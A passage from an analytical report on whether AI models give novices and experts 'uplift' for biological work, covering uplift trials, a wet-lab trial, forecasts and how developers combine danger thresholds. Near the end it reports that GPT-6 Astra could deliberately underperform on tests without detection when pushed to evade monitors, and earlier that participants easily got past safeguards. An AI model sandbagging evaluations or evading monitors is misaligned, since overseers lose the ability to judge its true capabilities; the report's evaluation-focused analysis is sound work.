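Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was the long virology task, for which the researchers gave all participants the main scientific paper they needed. Novices without models scored much higher on this task than on the other tests, probably because they didn't have to find the paper themselves. The baseline therefore included much of the help that a model might otherwise have provided. Novices without models did slightly better than those with models, but only about 15 people did this task,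 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other features of the study may have increased the measured uplift. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, and most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can have a dramatic effect on performance. Without a strong reason to find the answer, someone with only a search engine may give up sooner on a question they barely understand.

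The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers looked for complaints in participants' notes, so the figure is the share who never mentioned any difficulty. Many questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems, which models may have been unlikely to refuse.

#### The comparison with experts

Assisted novices scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the human pathogen test. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

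On these multiple-choice tests, experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

The difference doesn't affect the estimate of uplift, because novices had the same time limit with and without models. Novices without models also gained little from more time, as their scores stayed largely flat during a session. But experts could probably make better use of an extra hour, because they know where to look and can recognise a relevant result. To overtake the assisted novices, experts would need to get a quarter more answers right on the virology test and a third more on the human pathogen test.

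Novices recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, so comparing their half-hour answers with the experts' final answers would remove most of the novices' time advantage. The published scores show that novices with models and plenty of time can outperform experts working quickly, but not whether the novices could match what the same experts would do in their jobs.

The study had no expert baseline for its coding tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* provides one, but for models working alone. The models consistently matched or outperformed PhD biologists when the technical procedure was well documented, but had mixed results when the task required biological creativity.

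#### Models alone and assisted novices

Models often did better without the novices. The table compares assisted novices with models that answered the same kinds of question alone.

| Test | Novices with models (*a*) | Models alone (*m*) | *a* / *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1%, average model | 1.00 |
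| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1%, best model | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, a novice who pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would have scored nearly twice as high as the novices did. Some of this gap exists because the comparison uses the model that turned out to be best, and novices didn't know in advance which one to trust. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers.

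Checking the models' answers may also have lowered some participants' scores. About 83% of participants tried to verify the answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On tests that give credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others, a novice who changes one selection in a correct answer loses all the credit.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, seems to show the opposite pattern. But some participants found its questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. They used only 18 questions, with one participant for each. The models answered without searching the web, so the novices' higher score may partly reflect what they could look up.

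These results support using a model's own score as an early warning. Users could close much of the gap on such tests just by copying the model's answer, which requires no knowledge of biology. But copying works only when someone has already written a clear question.

### Why one study found large uplift and the other found little

Amazon's strict rule explains only part of the difference. The gains of 22.6 and 30.9 points on SecureBio's virology and pathogen tests are two to three times Amazon's minimum, and the overall gain of 12 points also exceeds it. The minimum is the only part of the rule that these results can be compared with, because Scale AI and SecureBio did not test whether models could improve finished work.

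Differences between the models probably explain more. Gupta and colleagues do not name their model, but if it was Nova 2.0 Lite, it was considerably weaker than those in the Scale AI study. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is above the experts' average, but OpenAI's o3 scored about twice that average. Participants in the Scale AI study could also compare several models, while those in Amazon's study had only one.

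Safeguards may have reduced Amazon's result too. Krishna and colleagues write that the low scores in three domains confirmed that the company's existing safety systems were effective, which suggests that those systems were active during the trial. If so, the study measured how much the model helps with its safeguards on, and someone who bypassed them might have gained more. Models are also much more likely to refuse a request for help with an attack plan than a question about a failed laboratory procedure.

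The two studies also gave assisted people different tools. In the Scale AI study, they could use the web as well as the models. Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model were "instead" given a search engine, which implies that people with the model did not have one. If so, Amazon compared people using a model with people using a search engine, and its result understates what someone with both could do.

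Finally, the tasks measure different things. A hard question has a correct answer that a model may be able to provide, and the novice only has to choose it. A plan has many parts, and a model that greatly improves one of them may barely change an expert's opinion of the whole plan. The ten people who answered the written questions also had two months to learn how to use the models, while Amazon's treatment group had one day. Nobody has given the same people both kinds of task with the same model, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

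### Earlier trials

The first controlled trials used planning tasks and found little uplift. In 2024, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model from summer 2023. Experts rated the two groups' plans about equally viable (p = 0.64). Some participants had trouble with the model's refusals, and 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

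OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse their questions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The biologists' gains were just short of Amazon's minimum of 10% of the scale, and the students' were less than half that minimum, so the trial would have met neither of Amazon's conditions. The larger gains for biologists fit the argument that people with more training benefit from a model sooner.

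Later trials with better models have mostly found more.

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Gains of up to 0.88 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, February 2026 | 57 novices | Odds ratio of 4.16 |
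| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Scores of 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without |
| Amazon and Nemesys Insights, July 2026 | 527 non-experts | Material uplift in one domain of four |

The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible laboratory protocols for a virology procedure than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

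Better models probably account for much of this rise, but the trials differ in too many other ways to measure how much. Anthropic's 2025 result also comes from very small groups, so the true ratios could be much lower or higher. Its 2026 trial is stronger evidence of uplift to experts, with a statistically significant gain of 27 points. That gain would be material by Amazon's standard for new plans. But Anthropic's graders judged none of the plans fully viable, so the assisted experts still fell short of what the task required despite a large relative gain.

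Amazon's trial had the most participants of the six, but it is the only one since 2024 that found little uplift. It should not outweigh the others, because a large trial gives a precise estimate only for the model and conditions it tested, and Amazon seems to have tested a relatively weak model with its safeguards on. Results on written tests and planning tasks may also overstate what people can do in practice, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests.

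*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on uplift studies in biology and other fields. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. A study that found dangerous uplift would be especially likely to raise such concerns, so the published trials may understate how much the models help.

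## Studies of hands-on laboratory work

A plan can look sound to an expert and still fail when a beginner tries to carry it out, so a few trials have put novices in real laboratories, with and without AI models. The largest was the eight-week trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. In that trial, AI models did not significantly improve novices' success at the three core tasks combined.

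### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could watch videos and read forums, but filters blocked every known AI tool, including AI answers in search results. The trial therefore measured uplift over a baseline without generative AI, like the baseline in Google DeepMind's framework. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers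 assigned them to groups.

Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

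The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
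| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

### What nine completions can show

The trial's preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three, so the measured uplift was slightly negative (P = 0.759). Two more completions in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The result says very little about relative uplift. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

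The difference in success rates is much less uncertain than their ratio, because so few people succeeded in either group. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The trial would therefore show fairly clearly that these models did not meet a threshold of a 25-point gain under these conditions, but it could not show whether they met a threshold of doubling the success rate.

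The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the internet group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

Luck in assigning people to groups may also have mattered more than one would expect from the number of participants. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core tasks. If success at the two had been independent, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, probably because a few capable people succeeded at both. One or two more such people in either group could have changed the main result.

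### Finer measures of progress

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, which makes those results more informative. The largest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher (P = 0.059). The researchers tested only for improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would give a P-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 percentage points and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

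After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the many successes at cell culture affect the estimate for harder tasks where few people succeeded. If AI helps a lot with some tasks and not at all with others, the average may be inaccurate for both groups.

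The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in a task come in sequence. Someone who reaches the sixth step has also completed the first five, so a few people who get far can put their group ahead at every step. A separate analysis allowed for this by looking only at how far each person got. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further.

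Getting further matters if people would finish given more time, but it matters less if novices get stuck on the last steps, since an unfinished product may be of no use. An eight-week trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. The finer measures make it unlikely that the models were useless, though a reader might conclude that from the main result alone.

### What forecasters had expected

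In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Gap |
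|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. They knew the most about the work but seem to have underestimated how hard it is for someone with no teacher. Their median forecasts nevertheless imply the smallest relative improvement, a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The virologists' figure is close to the statistical model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They may therefore have misjudged mainly the ability of novices rather than the effect of AI, but this is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and nine completions.

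Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Most forecasters evidently considered the trial weak evidence about the risk.

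### Why models that outscored experts helped so little

At least one model in the trial, o3, had outscored most virologists on written questions before the trial began, so it already met an absolute performance anchor based on such questions. Models of the same generation also made novices about five times as successful on the same kind of test. In the laboratory, the best estimate was that models made novices 1.4 times as successful on a typical task.

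The novices may have lacked hands-on skill, the models may have given wrong advice, or the novices may have failed to obtain or use good advice. Better models would correct wrong advice but would not make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

#### Hands-on skill

Jia and colleagues think that novices can learn basic manual skills within weeks but need years to acquire expert judgement. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. They think that treating all this tacit knowledge as one barrier makes it look harder to overcome than it is.

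The internet group's results test this argument, because its members had no teacher and no AI. By the end, 78% could handle small volumes of liquid accurately and 55% could keep cells alive through several rounds of growth. The researchers had expected fewer people to do the latter, since beginners usually learn that skill from a mentor. These results support Jia and colleagues' claim about basic techniques.

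The low success rates at virus production and cloning are harder to interpret. They fit the estimate that whole procedures take weeks to months to learn, but they show that competence at the basics does not quickly lead to success at the complete task. Jia and colleagues cite the 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems, but those students normally have teachers and teammates, so they are a poor guide to what an isolated novice can do. Arguments from laboratory experience also call for caution, because the virologists expected 30% of unaided novices to complete the core tasks, more than four times the actual rate.

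Hands-on skill cannot explain all the failures, because some of them occurred before any hands-on work began.

#### Wrong advice

In the first step of cloning, which can be done entirely on a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right method for joining them. One might expect a model that outscored most virologists on written tests to do this well.

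In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this step for SecureBio and RAND, using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to produce the correct result, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

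But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed what people used in their last attempt.

| AI group, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 therefore ended up with an approach that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Based on the original records, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

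These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the wrong choices reduced the success rate. If all 31 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have completed the task. The AI group's success rate at cloning would have been 32% instead of 16%, an uplift of about 14 points over the internet group's 18% rather than an apparent lack of uplift. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

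The conversations suggest that participants' wrong choices came from the models' advice, although a participant could also have misunderstood a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports that they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right things.

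Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers infer that a new trial might find more uplift. The comparison is strong evidence that the advice has improved, because it concerns problems that had stopped novices. But it measures the model's performance, *m*, at only one part of the work, and doesn't show how many people would have followed the better advice or succeeded afterwards.

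#### Poor use of good advice

Participants in the AI group had access to the models for eight weeks but used them very unevenly. The average was 23 prompts a day, but some people hardly used the models. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group, who couldn't use the models, became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

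The researchers found no significant relationship between heavy use of the models and success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test. If unskilled use were the main problem, the heaviest users might be expected to do best, but this result is weak evidence either way. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Prior experience with AI also made no significant difference, again with wide uncertainty.

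Poor questions and wrong answers are also hard to separate. A novice who leaves out an important detail may get a bad answer from a model that would have answered a specialist correctly, and whether the user or the model failed is partly a matter of definition. The 2026 models handle poor questions better, so this obstacle can shrink even if users learn nothing.

The three explanations seem to apply to different tasks. In cloning, about half of those who requested materials could not succeed because of wrong choices they had made on the computer, so better models could help a great deal. In cell culture, the models gave participants usable instructions, which probably helped them do somewhat better. In virus production, low success rates in both groups suggest that lack of skill or time was a large part of the problem. The popular explanation that AI cannot help because laboratory work depends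 on tacit knowledge therefore accounts for less of the result than it seems to from the headline numbers.

### Other laboratory evidence

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a similarly uncertain result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees without laboratory experience who attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model.

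| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all steps on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished all steps within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. If o1 made no difference and seven of the ten participants were going to finish within two attempts anyway, random assignment would put at least four of those seven in the AI group half the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have replaced some of the help o1 would otherwise have provided.

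The observations may be more useful than the counts. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. As in the Active Site trial, both the novices' manual skill and the quality and form of the advice mattered.

The UK AI Security Institute's internal studies were more positive, finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, according to Transformer. This describes how well novices perform with AI, but it doesn't establish uplift, because they might also have succeeded without it. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded without AI at a task that specialists had considered difficult.

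Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, even though they use it heavily, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Trained scientists presumably know what to ask, so novices' poor questions are unlikely to fully explain the gap. But AI may also save scientists little time simply because experiments cannot be sped up, which would not stop it from helping a novice succeed.

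### What the trial means for a threshold on novices

The Active Site trial's results for mid-2025 models lead to different conclusions depending on how a threshold is worded. The table applies illustrative thresholds to the core tasks, using the trial's 95% intervals.

| Threshold | Trial's estimate | Did the models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 25 percentage points | −10 to +7 points | No |
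| Success rate multiplied by 5 | 0.24 to 2.62 | No |
| Success rate multiplied by 2 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Unclear |
| Half of assisted novices succeed | 2% to 13% | No |

None of these settles whether the models "significantly" help novices, because the companies' thresholds don't define that word. A developer that considers a doubling significant could not use the trial to show that its model was below the threshold.

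The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt to cause harm. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and the researchers had split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so a real attacker would have to do more. But participants could not ask other people for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had only 156 hours, while an attacker might spend far longer. These conditions applied to both groups, so it is hard to say whether they made the uplift larger or smaller. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

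METR adds, in an essay by someone who helped run the trial, that the trial directly tested one kind of threat, in which a novice carries out established procedures. The trial provides little evidence about a model that helps a team of experts create something new, where it would be harder to recruit participants and to define success.

#### Models released since the trial

The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, a few days before the trial ended. The result was already uncertain for the models tested, so it is poor evidence that today's much stronger models are safe. The transcript analysis weakens this evidence further, because newer models have overcome some of the specific problems that limited the older ones.

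However, higher test scores since then do not establish that uplift has risen by a similar amount. Test designers have begun to make their tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw data from routine experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan the kind of cloning work that many of the novices failed at, but it does not measure whether the models' help improves results in the lab.

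After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave median predictions that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These predictions imply slow progress, but the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how many novices failed at cloning because of choices made on a computer. Forecasters have also often underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described tests of uplift with more advanced models as future studies.

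#### What a repeat could settle

The trial's most lasting result may be its measurement of *u*. METR notes that experts had disagreed about what novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and the trial now provides a baseline. Later trials could compare the results of people using new models with this baseline, even if people who have never relied on AI become hard to find. The baseline is imprecise, because the success rate was 5 in 76, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. It also applies only to the same tasks under similar conditions.

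METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Between trials, developers would still test each new model on benchmarks. The proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards after release if a trial shows large uplift. It therefore doesn't suit models with public weights, or models that could do intolerable harm before the next trial's results are available.

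METR also recommends that developers think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards. Parry and colleagues connected one possible result to risk by asking forecasters to suppose that a repeat found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. The increase in risk is smaller than the uplift partly because the estimate includes accidents and attacks by people who are not novices.

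The choice of trigger also determines how large the trial has to be. With a baseline of 6.6%, researchers would need about 58 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a gain of 25 percentage points, and Active Site's groups were larger than that. They would need about 530 per group for the same chance of detecting a doubling.

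## Choosing between the two kinds of threshold, or using both

A laboratory trial takes months, while a developer can rerun a written test on a new model within days. Developers therefore usually test the model alone first to rule out danger, and run trials with people only when they need to confirm that the model is dangerous. This worked while models did badly on the written tests. Leading models now do well on most of them, and developers have often replaced a model by the time its trial results are ready.

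### Ruling out and confirming

The Frontier Model Forum divides the process into three stages. A developer first compares the new model with older ones on benchmarks. If the new model may be more capable than any the developer already considers safe, the developer tests it for abilities that experts think most attackers lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests take between a few days and a couple of weeks. The developer moves to the third stage only if the model seems to supply all of these abilities. This stage simulates a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version of it with and without the model.

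Any stage can end with the conclusion that risk is low, but in the early stages that conclusion can be wrong because experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. The Forum's example is a model that fails a test of its ability to think up new threats but helps in ways that nobody tested.

Trials can also help developers set pass marks for cheaper tests, such as benchmarks. If novices start to succeed in the laboratory with models that score above 60% on a benchmark, developers can use 60% as its pass mark. Developers now base most pass marks on experts' scores instead.

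If a trial shows that a model provides large uplift, a stronger model released later probably provides at least as much. But a stronger model may provide a lot of uplift even if the trial showed little, so an out-of-date trial is useful mainly when it shows danger. A developer that has ruled out danger for a strong model can usually rule it out for a weaker one.

It isn't always clear which model is stronger. In SecureBio's tests for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score yet on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

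Once every new model passes the quick tests, each one needs a trial, and there isn't time to run them all. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later. A trial that started on the day of release and took eight weeks in the laboratory and four of analysis would have finished two weeks after the successor came out. A developer can delay the release, release the model with weaker safeguards until the trial is over, or apply stronger safeguards without waiting for the results.

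### Acting without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that reached the threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

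Anthropic's small uplift trial gave inconclusive evidence in the same direction. Opus 4 raised people's scores more than Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary safeguards. But the groups were so small that both estimates were very uncertain. Even an exact figure would not have settled the question, because the policy gave no number for "significantly".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but Anthropic could remove them from Opus 4 if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. More than fifteen months later, Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed this threshold, and it was still applying such safeguards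 to its leading models. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

The cybersecurity decision on Astra was much faster. In August 2026, after only a few days of results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI concluded within 25 days that Astra met the threshold.

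The difference in speed is largely due to the threshold. OpenAI's experts could test what Astra could do alone by having it attack real software in isolation. Anthropic had to judge what novices could do with Opus 4 on a task that nobody can safely run in full. Both companies treated being unable to rule out danger as enough reason to act, which makes sense if unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger. Even so, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

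### What recent decisions rely on

Trials with a control group play at most a supporting part in the main decisions from June to September 2026.

| Developer | Model | Threshold | Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Automated AI research | Not crossed | Scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Known weapons | Treated as crossed, with the same safeguards as Claude Opus 4.8 | Risk no higher than Mythos 5's |
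| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons | Treated as crossed | More capable than models already treated this way |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel weapons | Not crossed | Judgements by experts who used the model |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | High, biology | Treated as crossed | Three of four written tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology | Not crossed | Four prediction tasks |
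| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed | Benchmarks and attacks on real software |

Several of these decisions depend on comparisons with earlier models. For known weapons, the comparisons go back to models that Anthropic treated as dangerous as a precaution, because it could not show they weren't, so comparison with them does not show that a later model is dangerous.

The companies also use different pass marks on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic uses the experts' average score, while OpenAI uses their 80th percentile. The choice no longer matters in practice, because both companies' leading models score far above both marks.

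Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports experts' ratings of the model's uplift for novel weapons on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and 4 to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert gave it a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace world-leading specialists. But the panel was too small to show that other experts would agree, especially since the three chemists disagreed so much.

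Anthropic also ran an exercise that came closer to a direct test of substitution. Five teams, each pairing biologists with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure.

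This suggests that generalists with the model can nearly match specialists with the model. Every team had access to the model, so the results don't show whether generalists using it can match specialists working without it. There was also no control group of generalists without the model, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace scarce experts in weapons work, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

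### Requiring either test or both

A developer that tests a model alone and also runs a trial with people has to decide what to do when the results disagree. It could apply stronger safeguards if either result indicates danger, or only if both do. Suppose each method flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

- Under the "either" rule, a dangerous model escapes only if both tests miss it, so the rule catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. It wrongly flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of safe models.
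- Under the "both" rule, the developer catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of safe ones.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| Either | 96 | 4 | 324 | 23% |
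| Both | 64 | 36 | 36 | 64% |

The "either" rule misses 32 fewer dangerous models than the "both" rule but flags 288 more safe ones. It is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. The ratio is nine because there are nine safe models for every dangerous one. The case for "either" gets stronger as the share of dangerous models rises. If half of all models were dangerous, it would be better whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm.

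Current thresholds differ in how many of their conditions a model must meet. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, whereas Amazon requires a model to meet all of its criteria.

A developer can also end up with the "both" rule without intending to. If it runs trials only on models that the cheap test flags, and applies safeguards only when the trial confirms the danger, it will miss 36 of the 100 dangerous models. It can miss fewer by making the cheap test more sensitive. If the test flags 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, the two stages together catch 79 dangerous models and flag 108 safe ones, but the developer has to run 639 trials instead of 260.

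A developer that applies safeguards as soon as the cheap test flags a model protects against all 80 of the dangerous models the test catches. But if the developer removes the safeguards whenever a later trial finds no danger, the number falls back to 64. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence to remove safeguards than to apply them.

None of these rules works well once the cheap test flags every model. The "either" rule then flags all 1,000, and the "both" rule gives the same results as the trial alone.

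#### When the tests make the same mistakes

The figures of 96% and 64% depend on the tests' mistakes being independent. The table shows how the figures change if the mistakes overlap more or less than they would by chance.

| Overlap between the tests' mistakes | Either: caught | Either: wrongly flagged | Both: caught | Both: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never make a mistake on the same model | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
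| Independent | 96% | 36% | 64% | 4% |
| Half of each test's mistakes are shared | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| They always make mistakes on the same models | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Some problems affect both tests. Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in automated tests, red teaming and uplift trials, so it used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training for much of this work. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. A model that did this without being pushed to could look harmless on a benchmark and also give poor help in a trial. If the same experts choose the tasks for both tests, they may overlook the same danger in both.

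Uneven skills, by contrast, make the two tests disagree, because the tests measure different things. A model can fail a task alone and still help a novice a great deal, or outscore experts and provide little uplift. The "either" rule gains the most from having both tests when they disagree. Few models have gone through both kinds of test, so nobody can estimate well how much they overlap.

### Models that act with little human help

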